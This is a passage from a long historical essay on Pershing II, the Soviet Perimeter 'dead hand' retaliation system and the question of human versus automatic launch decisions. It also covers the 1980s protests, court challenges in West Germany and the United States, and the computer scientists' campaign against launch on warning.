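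There is less evidence that Soviet leaders planned to automate launch because of Pershing II. On 20 October 1983 Ustinov spoke in secret to the Warsaw Pact defence ministers. He promised more medium- and shorter-range missiles, new land-based cruise missiles, high combat readiness, and unspecified steps to show the Americans that distance would not protect them (Ustinov, 1983, *Statement by CPSU Central Committee and USSR Minister of Defense*). Neither automatic launch nor launch on warning appears in the published extracts. This is only weak evidence that no such plan existed, because the extracts have gaps and Ustinov might not have told his allies about the Soviet command system.

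The public countermeasures also mostly involved weapons. When deployment began, Andropov broke off the Geneva talks, as reported in Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. He lifted a freeze on SS-20s that American officials considered largely fictional, and promised to move missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia and send more submarines towards the American coast. *The Soviets’ counter gambit*, a newspaper analysis from the time, points out that Moscow could present any modernisation it already wanted as retaliation.

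The Soviet Union was improving its ability to launch on warning. In January 1983 the CIA director, William Casey, told President Reagan that the Soviets had been building a "20 minute launch-on-warning capability", but that Pershing II would give them only eight minutes. If Casey was right, this work began before the missiles arrived, and launch on warning would have been a poor response to them because it needed more than eight minutes. A dead hand system would have suited such a short warning time better, and the Soviet Union was already developing one, Perimeter.

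Soviet forces also prepared to destroy the Pershings before anyone could fire them. Maloney describes a special Soviet military intelligence unit, based in Hungary with its own helicopters, assigned to hunt them down. According to a CIA assessment of June 1983, Soviet forces would first attack the Pershing units with conventional weapons. If the war became nuclear, they would fire 20 to 25 missiles, probably SS-20s, at the units' likely locations. Maloney calculates that 60 to 75 warheads could have exploded over southern West Germany as a result. People living near the bases were therefore in at least as much danger from a deliberate Soviet strike as from an automatic one.

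Soviet leaders could fear the missiles and still exaggerate the consequences to stop them. The CIA's December 1982 memo describes them as "very serious" about getting an agreement or putting the United States in an equivalent position. In June 1983 Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman about nuclear war through "miscalculation", according to the National Security Archive (2013). That November, Ustinov publicly acknowledged that Soviet forces could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

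American officials also used Pershing II's flight time as a bargaining tool. At the January 1983 meeting, Weinberger argued for keeping the missile, which worried Moscow more than any other, telling Reagan it was "the only leverage we have on them".

### The protests and the fear of war by mistake

The protests were among the largest in Western Europe since 1945. The Village Voice's *Annals of the Age of Reagan* describes marches in London, Brussels, Bonn, Rome, Milan and Paris against both the SS-20 and the American missiles. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981. In October 1983, organisers counted more than a million protesters across West Germany in one week, many of them in a human chain over 100 km long from Stuttgart to Neu-Ulm. About half a million people marched in The Hague that month.

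The main West German demand, set out in the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980, was that the government withdraw its consent to the deployment. The organisers said several million people had signed the appeal. Other groups wanted both alliances to remove their nuclear weapons from Europe, and some activists blocked the roads to the bases.

The Soviet Union and its allies paid for some of this activity through communist parties and front organisations. But the CIA's analysts recognised that the movement had "indigenous roots" and a momentum of its own. They also noted that activists who blamed both sides for the arms race worried Soviet officials. Soviet money does not explain why so many people marched, or affect whether their argument about warning time was correct.

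Computer scientists made the most specific version of that argument. Borning accepted that Soviet talk of launch on warning had political motives, but he thought there were "real military issues as well". He noted that Soviet computing was several years behind American computing. He had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had produced false alarms, and he doubted that the Soviet government would disclose any. In fact, Stanislav Petrov had dealt with a Soviet false alarm two months before the first Pershings arrived. In 1984 West German computer scientists founded their own peace association, the Forum Informatiker für Frieden.

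If Soviet leaders thought a US surprise attack was possible, they might shorten their checks, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. This argument did not require the United States to be planning such an attack, but it did assume that Moscow would change its procedures in response, and there is little evidence that it did.

### The West German constitutional complaints

The West German parliament voted for deployment on 22 November 1983. According to Maloney, the first missiles landed at Ramstein Air Base that evening, and the first battery was ready for combat by 15 December. On 16 December, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the deployment.

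The complainants relied on the constitutional right to life and physical integrity. They argued that the missiles made West Germany a target for a pre-emptive strike. They also claimed that the short flight time would push the Soviet Union towards a rapid response that depended on computers, so that a technical fault or a misread signal could start a nuclear war.

The court rejected the complaints without deciding whether this was true. It reasoned that any such attack would be the decision of the Soviet Union, a foreign state that the West German constitution did not bind. The West German government was therefore not legally responsible for it in the way the complainants claimed. The judges added that they had no legal standard for judging how the Soviet Union might react, and that this judgment belonged to the institutions responsible for foreign and defence policy.

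The Greens, who had entered parliament that March, brought a different case. They argued that the government could not let an American president decide on the use of nuclear missiles from West German soil unless parliament passed a law allowing it. In December 1984 the court ruled against them as well, mainly because it considered the arrangement already covered by the laws approving West Germany's membership of NATO. One judge, Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz, dissented.

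The first ruling left a gap in legal protection. The complainants feared that West Germany would accept the missiles, the Soviet Union would shorten its procedures, and a machine would then make a mistake. Because the last steps would happen in Moscow, no West German court would examine the risk, even though it could kill West Germans. American courts also avoided ruling on the danger itself when opponents of launch on warning sued the US government.

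### The 1987 treaty

The dispute over Pershing II ended with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, including every Pershing II and every SS-20. Inspectors from each side checked that the other was complying.

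NATO governments argued that the deployment had made the 1987 INF Treaty possible. The Heritage Foundation's *Missiles in Europe* had made a similar case beforehand, warning that delay would reward Soviet stubbornness and give Moscow a "de facto veto" over NATO's planning. The treaty's terms give this view some support. In November 1981, Reagan had offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and Moscow had refused. In 1987, after the American missiles had arrived, it accepted much the same deal.

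However, deployment at first ended the talks, which did not resume until 1985. In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on these missiles depended on limits to American missile defence. American officials had not expected their offer to succeed. Maloney quotes a CIA memo of November 1981 that described an unstated consensus in Washington that no agreement could be both negotiable and in the American interest. The United States made the offer partly to keep European governments and voters behind the deployment. The missiles gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a treaty, but the deal probably also required a leader like Gorbachev.

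The treaty restored the minutes of warning that Soviet leaders had lost to Pershing II, without anyone having to rely on a faster computer. Some short-warning threats remained because the treaty did not cover missiles at sea. Borning had already noted that the next American submarine missile, the Trident D-5, would be similarly accurate, and it entered service in 1990.

### Missiles in Europe since 2019

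The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, that broke the range limit. Russia denied this and let the treaty lapse. It offered not to deploy such missiles where the United States did not, but NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

In July 2024 the American and German governments announced that the United States would begin temporary deployments of longer-range missiles in Germany in 2026. The missiles would all carry conventional warheads and would include Tomahawk cruise missiles and a hypersonic weapon still in development, later named Dark Eagle. The US Army puts Dark Eagle's range at about 2,775 km, so one fired from the old Pershing bases could easily reach Moscow. By the end of 2025 the United States had not sent the missiles.

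Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Ukrainian military intelligence put its flight time at 15 minutes. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this attack. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying such weapons, and in December its defence ministry reported that Oreshnik missiles had gone on duty in Belarus, which borders three NATO members.

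## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after the leadership's death

Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand system, went on duty in January 1985, and Russia apparently still has it. Evidence, much of it from people who worked on the system, suggests that a few officers in a bunker had to make the final decision to launch a nuclear counter-attack. Earlier Western reports had described a machine that could start one by itself.

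### How it worked

In the late 1960s a Soviet government commission recommended relying on ride-out, which meant absorbing an attack before retaliating. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that this depended on communications as well as on strong silos. A missile that survived an attack would be useless if nobody was left to order its launch or the order could not get through. Perimeter addressed both problems. The table combines the main accounts of how it worked.

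| Step | What happens | Human or automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | Leaders switch the system on in a crisis or after a warning | Human |
| Detection | Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Automatic |
| Link test | Equipment checks for contact with the leadership and the General Staff | Automatic |
| Decision | Duty officers in a bunker order the command rockets to launch | Human |
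| Broadcast | The rockets transmit launch orders and codes as they fly | Automatic |
| Launch | Missiles that receive the signal fire | Automatic |

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the channels that a launch order would use. Before sending it, the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably have held a conference call. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. The preliminary command did not launch any missiles, so the leaders could send it before they were sure of an attack.

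The same command could authorise a reserve command post to retaliate without the leaders. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, gives three conditions. The leader must have given permission in advance, the equipment must confirm that he is out of contact, and sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions inside the country. The sensors reacted to light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure.

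HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio enthusiasts' website, describes the link test in more detail. If the line to the General Staff still worked, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the line was dead, authority would pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker. These times are among the least certain details of the system.

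The officers could then launch the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. Over the next 20 to 50 minutes, the rockets would fly above the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlocked the missiles. Silo missiles could launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too, but their crews would have had to act on it.

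The Soviets had a practical reason to bypass the missile crews. Many officers who received launch orders in exercises tried to call headquarters to confirm them, according to *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Checking such an order was sensible, but after a decapitation strike there might be no headquarters to call.

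The United States also had command rockets. According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), six Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters, and their crews would read the launch order into a recording device before firing them. Unlike Perimeter's signal, which went straight to the missiles, a recorded voice is meant for people to hear.

### The test of 13 November 1984

Blair made the system widely known in the *New York Times* in October 1993. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed important details. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed a 1984 test in which the Soviets fired two missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked both missiles but noticed nothing unusual.

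The General Staff started the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the unlock codes and allowed the station to operate on its own. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, in this case a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One of the SS-18s then left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

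The test showed that a rocket could relay an order from the General Staff to a missile. It is much weaker evidence that the system could decide to retaliate, because the General Staff had started the process and the organisers could only have simulated the nuclear explosions that the sensors were supposed to detect.

Sources disagree about whether Perimeter entered service in 1984 or 1985. Slate quotes a 2003 article in which Blair gave 1984 and a British book review that gives January 1985. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* also gives the later date. It dates the first successful flight of a command rocket, which carried a stand-in for the transmitter, to 26 December 1979. A 2012 West Hawaii Today article about the Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich also gives 1985 as the start of combat duty. The likely explanation is that writers who give 1984 are counting from the November 1984 test,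 and that regular duty began about two months later.

### Whether a machine could give the order

Most of what is known about the decision step comes from retired officials. John Hines, an American defence analyst, interviewed several of them for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon study. Yarynich, who had been assigned to get the troubled system working, talked to Hoffman and was the main source for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), an article in *Wired*.

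| Who | Connection to the system | Account of the final decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Responsible for the missile forces' control systems | Sensors could trigger the launch, and nobody had to press a button |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Designed the automatic trigger | The military rejected his design |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser to the chief of the General Staff | Work on automatic systems stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable |
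| Vitalii Kataev | Official in the party's defence department | Sensors could launch the rockets once the leaders had unblocked the system |
| Bruce Blair, 1993 | Outside analyst | A small team carried out mechanical procedures, and the rest was automatic |
| Bruce Blair, 2003 | Outside analyst | "Semi-automatic", with one person in a bunker able to launch |
| Valery Yarynich | Worked on the deployed system | Officers made the decision and could refuse |
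| David Hoffman, 2009 | Journalist | Officers in a bunker worked through a short checklist |

Part of the disagreement is over what to call the system. Only two of its six steps needed people, so "automatic" fairly describes most of it. Blair's label for the system changed more over the years than his description of its equipment. In 1993 he mentioned the small team, but described its members as having so little to decide that they were effectively part of the machinery. In 2003 he stressed that a person had to perform the last act, and in 2014 he was again writing about an apparatus that "automated retaliation".

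People added to the confusion by using the nickname "Dead Hand" both for the whole of Perimeter and for a sensor trigger that would have launched the command rockets without the officers. According to *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a blog post based on the Kataev interview, the leaders could launch the command rockets themselves if they had no time for normal procedures, and the Dead Hand was a second way to launch the same rockets.

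Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other. In December 1992 Korobushin said that an automatic system was "in place" but would stay off until a crisis. Nine months later Surikov said that his superiors had approved his sensor trigger but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov added that Akhromeev acted on Korobushin's advice and that the trigger "was never realized".

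Surikov's account is easier to believe. A designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work, and Danilevich also said the project had stopped. Korobushin was arguing that an American strategy of attacking Soviet leaders would have been futile, which gave him a reason to make the system sound unstoppable. The plan could also have changed late, since Hines thought Akhromeev rejected the trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, only a few months before Perimeter went on duty.

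The 2001 chapter describes another automatic design. The rockets would launch if the leaders had activated the command post and it did not receive an order to stop within a set time. This would have put a human on the loop, able to cancel after a false alarm, but the planners saw that the cancellation might fail. If the phone lines had broken down, a leader could not have cancelled the launch, and it would have started a war.

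Podvig writes that Soviet documents from the 1980s contain a related proposal to switch on an automatic mode in a period of high tension and tell the adversary about it. The leadership did not support it enough, and he concludes that the command system never operated in that mode. Some writers still disagree. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several of the men Hines interviewed said the Soviet Union had deployed an automatic trigger. The command system's secrecy makes certainty impossible, but the documents and the designer's testimony both support the view that a human would decide whether to launch.

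Accounts differ on whether the officers in the bunker would have exercised their own judgment. Yarynich regarded them as a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to fire, because retaliation would be pointless with half the world already destroyed. Hoffman, whom Beudot quotes, expected a well-drilled crew to "naturally push the button" once the conditions on the checklist were met. The crew would have had less basis for judgment than Stanislav Petrov had during the false alarm of 1983. Petrov knew his equipment's faults and could report his doubts to a superior. By the time the bunker crew had authority to act, they would have lost contact with their superiors, and their conclusion would already have been set by the checklist.

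### Why the Soviet Union built it

The Soviet Union built Perimeter mainly because it feared a decapitation strike. Beudot dates the start of work to 1974, five years before NATO decided to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, so the missiles cannot have been the original reason for the system. They did make it more urgent, and Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet fear of a decapitation strike grew in the late 1970s as NATO prepared to station them.

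American presidents had dealt with the same danger by giving commanders advance authority to retaliate. Blair wrote in 2014 that Soviet leaders would not do this because predelegation was "anathema" in a political culture that concentrated control at the top. They dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter instead.

Perimeter differed less from American predelegation than it appears. Once the leaders had activated it and then lost contact, fairly junior officers could start a nuclear counter-attack, which seems to be a form of predelegation. In 1993 Blair called the American arrangements a version of the doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry", because lost communications and signs of nuclear explosions would trigger both. The Soviet system kept tighter control in peacetime, because its bunker crew could not launch until the General Staff sent part of the codes, whereas Eisenhower's commanders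 always had their authority. It also used machines for checks that an American commander would have had to make himself.

The leaders' fear and poor health may also have mattered. Burr and Savranskaya recount that at an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to press a button and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when Perimeter went on duty, was seriously ill and died about two months later. Beudot argues that the system relieved frightened and ailing men of some of the responsibility. This is plausible, but it is inferred from their character and health, not from any record of why they approved the project.

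### The argument that a dead hand calms leaders

Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, and the officers in the bunker could still retaliate if it was real and the leader died. Thompson calls Perimeter a "self-deterrent", because it was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders.

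A simple calculation captures the argument. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, and r the probability that retaliation will still be possible after waiting. V is the value that the leader places on retaliating, and C is the harm of starting a war by mistake. If an immediate launch would certainly get through, it is the better choice only when

p(1 − r)V > (1 − p)C.

Suppose V and C are equal. If r is 0.2, the leader should fire when the warning is more than about 56 percent likely to be real. If Perimeter raises r to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. These numbers are invented, and a leader who cared more about avoiding a mistaken war would have a higher threshold in both cases. Still, the more confident leaders are that they can retaliate later, the less reason they have to fire on a warning.

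The calculation also depends on the leaders believing the higher value of r, and the witnesses disagree about whether they did. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their communications and missiles to survive an attack, so they preferred to strike first if war seemed imminent. Korobushin said the main aim had been to launch as soon as the early-warning system detected an attack. An order could go from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds.

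Podvig, by contrast, describes a military that expected heavy losses and planned around them. According to one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. He argues that Soviet leaders did not feel they had to launch their missiles before losing them. If so, Perimeter supported an existing policy of waiting, and it is difficult to say how much it further reduced the pressure to launch quickly.

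There is no good historical test of how Perimeter affects a leader's choice between firing and waiting. The false alarm that Petrov handled came more than a year before Perimeter entered service. The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 came later, and Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase. But a senior Russian general who was on duty that day told Blair that the alarm was over before anyone contacted Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin re-enacted the event to look tough. If the general was right, Yeltsin never had to make that choice.

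#### The secrecy

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the title character points out that a doomsday machine is useless if nobody knows about it. But George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. Even Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when it was built, said nobody had told him about it.

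This objection defeats the claim that Perimeter deterred an American attack, at least in the 1980s, but not Yarynich's argument, since a leader can be reassured by a system that only his own side knows about. The secrecy also meant that American officials who worried that Moscow might fire on a false warning could not take Perimeter into account. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that its procedures emphasised delayed retaliation. Yarynich later wondered whether publicising Perimeter could turn it into an ordinary deterrent.

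#### The sensors

When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set Perimeter off, Korobushin replied that it was not switched on in normal times. His answer covers only peacetime accidents. The leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous, and Blair thought the risk of accidental launch would clearly be higher then.

Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact helps only if the two are unlikely to happen together by accident. An earthquake might cut a cable and shake the seismic sensors, but it would not produce a nuclear flash or radiation. A single nuclear bomb in Moscow, however, could set off every type of sensor, kill the leaders and cut the line to the General Staff at once, even if it came from terrorists or exploded by accident. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably because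 they would suspect an accident. The officers in the bunker would have had to show the same restraint, perhaps without knowing how many bombs had exploded.

Perimeter thus gave the leaders more time to think but left the bunker crew in a worse position than the leaders. Whether this reduced the overall danger depends on how often leaders would otherwise have fired on a false warning, and on how often a crew would have misjudged a real explosion. No public evidence gives a reliable figure for either. The Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic asteroid impact across the command system as a whole, but that standard did not cover a mistaken launch by officers who had permission.

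### What is known of it today

In December 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said that it was working and had been improved, as *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reports. But he added that Russia could launch only the missiles that survived a first strike.

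Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote instead that Russia took the system off duty in June 1995 to satisfy the Americans. Yesin was better placed to know, because he was chief of the missile forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996. Timoshenko may have been thinking of the retirement of older command rockets. Blair had reported in 1993 that some of these rockets were on newer mobile launchers.

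The bunker has probably moved. In 1993 Blair placed the radio station about 40 miles south of Moscow. By 2003 he was describing a command post inside Kosvinsky mountain in the Urals. This post had recently opened and could send very-low-frequency radio signals through the granite. Descriptions of officers waiting under the Urals in 1985 therefore seem to combine two periods.

In a 2025 account, Podvig describes Perimeter as a backup channel that people control, and he expects the basic procedures to be much as they were in Soviet times. Possessing Perimeter has not led Russia to renounce launch on warning. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a mass launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suggests that Russia may have added these passages to keep an attacker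 guessing.

The system returned to the news during an online quarrel over President Donald Trump's deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine. On 31 July 2025 Trump mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India and warned Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, to watch his words. Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that there was no such thing. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions", without saying whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin played down the dispute and said that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

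Medvedev's post was a taunt and gave no information about whether Russia had activated or changed the system. Perimeter is built to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it threatens the United States only if the United States strikes first or the system errs. A post on Podvig's website, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, is titled "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away". American commentators had by then spent several years debating whether the United States should build a similar system.

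## The lawsuits against launch on warning and the computer scientists' campaign

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in July 1984, and Johnson lost his appeal in November 1985 on different grounds. A later suit also failed to stop the practice. Johnson's backers included a new association of computer scientists who feared that their profession's work could help start a nuclear war.

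### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, according to the guide to CPSR's archive, Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025). One of the founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, an early computerised air-defence system. Researchers from Stanford joined, and the group chose its name in the summer of 1982.

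*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how CPSR copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who used their expertise to campaign against nuclear war. In its first general statement, CPSR said its members were "particularly alarmed" by the growing role of computers in the threat of nuclear war. When CPSR registered as a non-profit in 1983, its guidelines ruled out lobbying for specific legislation, so it mostly published a newsletter, talked to the press and set up local chapters.

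CPSR members disagreed about whether to argue that computerised weapons were wrong or that they would not work. In the early years they mostly made the technical argument, which they could support as experts. Making this argument went against their financial interests, because the military dominated American computer science funding. Some members lost professional opportunities, and a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth.

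As Finn and DuPont explain, CPSR opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for automatic defences against missiles, because its software was likely to contain errors. The software engineer David Parnas became the best-known advocate of this view. The same reasoning applies to warning systems. Programmers can test software only against situations they have thought of, and they usually discover the remaining errors when it fails in use. Nobody has observed a large nuclear attack, so the first one would be the first full test of the software. Simulations help, but their writers may overlook the same things as the programmers. The false alarm of 1960 resulted from an oversight of this kind, a failure to account for the moonrise.

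Better engineering removes some errors. After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD added cyclic redundancy checks, calculations that detect changes to a message in transit. Schaefer, who belonged to a similar group called High Technology Professionals for Peace, pointed out that these checks miss some errors. They also cannot detect a mistake that was in the original message.

The officers in the command posts had never seen a nuclear attack either, but in 1979 and 1980 they noticed problems that no program had flagged, such as missile counts that made no sense. CPSR's argument is therefore a stronger reason to give people time to check computers than to remove computers from warning systems.

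### Johnson's definition and his two claims

Johnson's complaint defined launch on warning as any set of procedures under which nuclear missiles might be launched in retaliation for an electronic warning of attack, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun with the country presumed responsible. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, read out the definition on 10 July 1985 at the appeal hearing before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Ninth Circuit, 1985).

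The definition was broad enough to cover procedures that the president might never use, but it applied only in peacetime. Brisson explained that "hostilities" meant any actual fighting, with guns or nuclear warheads, and agreed that the complaint would no longer apply once there was a war. The definition therefore excluded a false alarm during a conventional war, when officers might be most likely to believe it. It also excluded missiles that only intercept other missiles.

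Johnson made two constitutional claims. The first was that launch on warning took away Congress's power to declare war, because a false alarm could commit the country to a nuclear war before Congress could vote. Sidney Lens, a left-wing critic of US policy, had raised a similar objection in 1981. Lens, whom Schaefer quotes, feared giving launch authority to "generals, surveying radar and computers" when presidents had already taken over much of Congress's role.

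Johnson's second claim was that launch on warning handed the president's judgement to a computer. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and Brisson argued that this power includes a discretion he may not delegate to a machine. When a judge asked whether Congress could resolve these objections, she answered that it could resolve the one about declaring war but not the one about the computer, so on her view even a law authorising automatic retaliation would be unconstitutional.

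Johnson asked only for a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional, not for an order to stop it. He relied on officials' public statements and the Hart and Goldwater report's figures for false alarms, and did not try to prove what secret orders the missile crews had. Brisson suggested that after a declaration, members of the armed forces might be willing to testify, and that their evidence could support a request for an injunction. The government had not answered the complaint, so at this stage the judges had to assume that the complaint's factual allegations were true.

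### What the judges asked

John Penrose, the government's lawyer, did not defend launch on warning on its merits. He said the issue was whether a court should be considering it at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens.

He relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to Congress and the president. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court had set out tests for identifying such disputes, including whether the Constitution assigns the matter to another branch of government and whether judges have a workable standard for deciding it. Penrose argued that launch on warning was a military and diplomatic matter that, under both tests, courts should not decide.

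One judge objected that the Constitution clearly gives only Congress the power to declare war. Penrose replied that presidents may commit forces to limited conflicts without a declaration. Asked whether firing nuclear missiles would be limited, he said it would be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," the judge answered. Penrose argued, more seriously, that nobody expected Congress to debate and vote before a nuclear war.

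A judge then restated Johnson's theory that if a computer would decide whether to strike, setting up the system was itself a decision to go to war if certain events occurred. The judge asked whether that decision didn't require the approval of Congress. Penrose answered that Congress had approved by paying for the research and equipment. The judge rejected this, saying that many earlier cases had held that providing money does not amount to approval. The funding argument seems particularly weak for launch on warning, because the same missiles can also ride out an attack, so paying for them does not show that Congress agreed to any particular orders for their use.

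Under further questioning, Penrose conceded that courts could sometimes decide whether a president was waging war unlawfully. His example was a long war that continued against the wishes of Congress.

The judges were also sceptical of Johnson's case. One asked Penrose whether, if foreign bombers were over American soil around the time of Pearl Harbor, the president would have to convene Congress before sending up fighters or before attacking the airfield the bombers came from. Penrose said no to both. If that is right, the president can answer a sudden attack without a vote, which is a serious problem for the claim about declaring war. But the judge had assumed that someone had identified the bombers, whereas the danger in launch on warning is that there may be no attack. The judge accepted that machines make mistakes and that the United States might "start the war rather than defend ourselves",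 but he doubted that the Constitution therefore prohibited the government from studying such a system, or from building one with money from Congress.

Penrose tried to show how extreme that prohibition would be. He said a missile from a submarine off Washington might arrive in three minutes, and that the time might fall to 90 seconds the following year. He argued that Johnson's theory would stop Congress and the president from building a system that might deter such an attack. The three-minute figure was not outlandish, since the Pentagon's 1981 study had considered a very similar attack. But on Bruce Blair's timetable, crews would still be rating the warning after three minutes. Any launch within that time would have to be almost entirely automatic, so Penrose's example made Johnson's claim about computers look more plausible.

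The judges also raised deterrence. One thought that the ability to respond would be "a powerful deterrent from shooting in the first place", but added that the matter might be beyond his capability, which was itself a reason to treat it as a political question. Penrose agreed about deterrence and compared launch on warning to the American refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which some people defended because it left adversaries uncertain.

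A judge also remarked that every machine is fallible, including cars. But drivers use cars every day, and manufacturers learn from the failures. CPSR worried about systems that nobody could learn to trust in this way.

Brisson had more trouble when a judge asked the simple factual question of whether the complaint alleged that a launch-on-warning capability already existed. She first said that it did, then that the capability was "openly threatened and certainly possible". She then accepted the judge's description of a capability still under development, and finally said that the complaint might need amending. This uncertainty was very damaging, because a court needs to know what it would be ruling on.

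### Two rulings and a second suit

The trial judge had dismissed the case as a political question. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985, but for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts may not give "advisory" opinions about situations that have not arisen. The appeals court therefore did not decide either of Johnson's constitutional claims.

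By then the American war plan had for six years included an option to launch Minuteman missiles on warning, and crews had practised it for longer. Johnson's definition covered any procedures under which such a launch "may occur", so it would have included this option. The court could still have been right that launch on warning was not official policy. In his secret Directive 13, Reagan said that the United States did not rely on it. Presidents could truthfully deny having such a policy while the military prepared to launch on warning, and Johnson had sued over those preparations.

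Johnson sued again, and the same appeals court decided that case in 1988. Judge Beezer's opinion describes the new complaint as being about the "implementation" of launch on warning. That focus addressed the weakness that had defeated the first suit, but the second suit changed nothing in practice.

### The difficulty of suing over a secret procedure

Johnson avoided a dispute over classified documents by relying on public information. But the appeals court wanted evidence that launch on warning had been officially adopted. He had none, and the people who could have provided it worked for the defendant. He also could not wait to sue until the procedure had harmed him, because that harm would be a nuclear war.

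Proof alone might not have been enough, because courts also turned away people who challenged weapons that the government had openly announced. In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (S.D.N.Y., 1984), two members of Congress and people living near a British air base asked a New York court to stop the United States from deploying 96 cruise missiles at the base. They argued that the missiles created a substantial risk of nuclear war or an accident. The judge held that courts had no manageable standards for reviewing the deployment, and the Second Circuit (1985) did not fault his analysis. In September 1985 another federal judge refused to block the test of an anti-satellite weapon, again calling it a political question (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Refuses to Block Test of ASAT Weapon*). West Germany's constitutional court had similarly declined to judge how Moscow might react to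 the Pershing II missiles.

Suing after an attack may also fail. The owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States had destroyed sought $50 million in compensation (D.C. Circuit, 2010). One court dismissed the claim, holding that the enemy target of a military strike has no right to compensation, and an appeals court held that the claim raised a political question.

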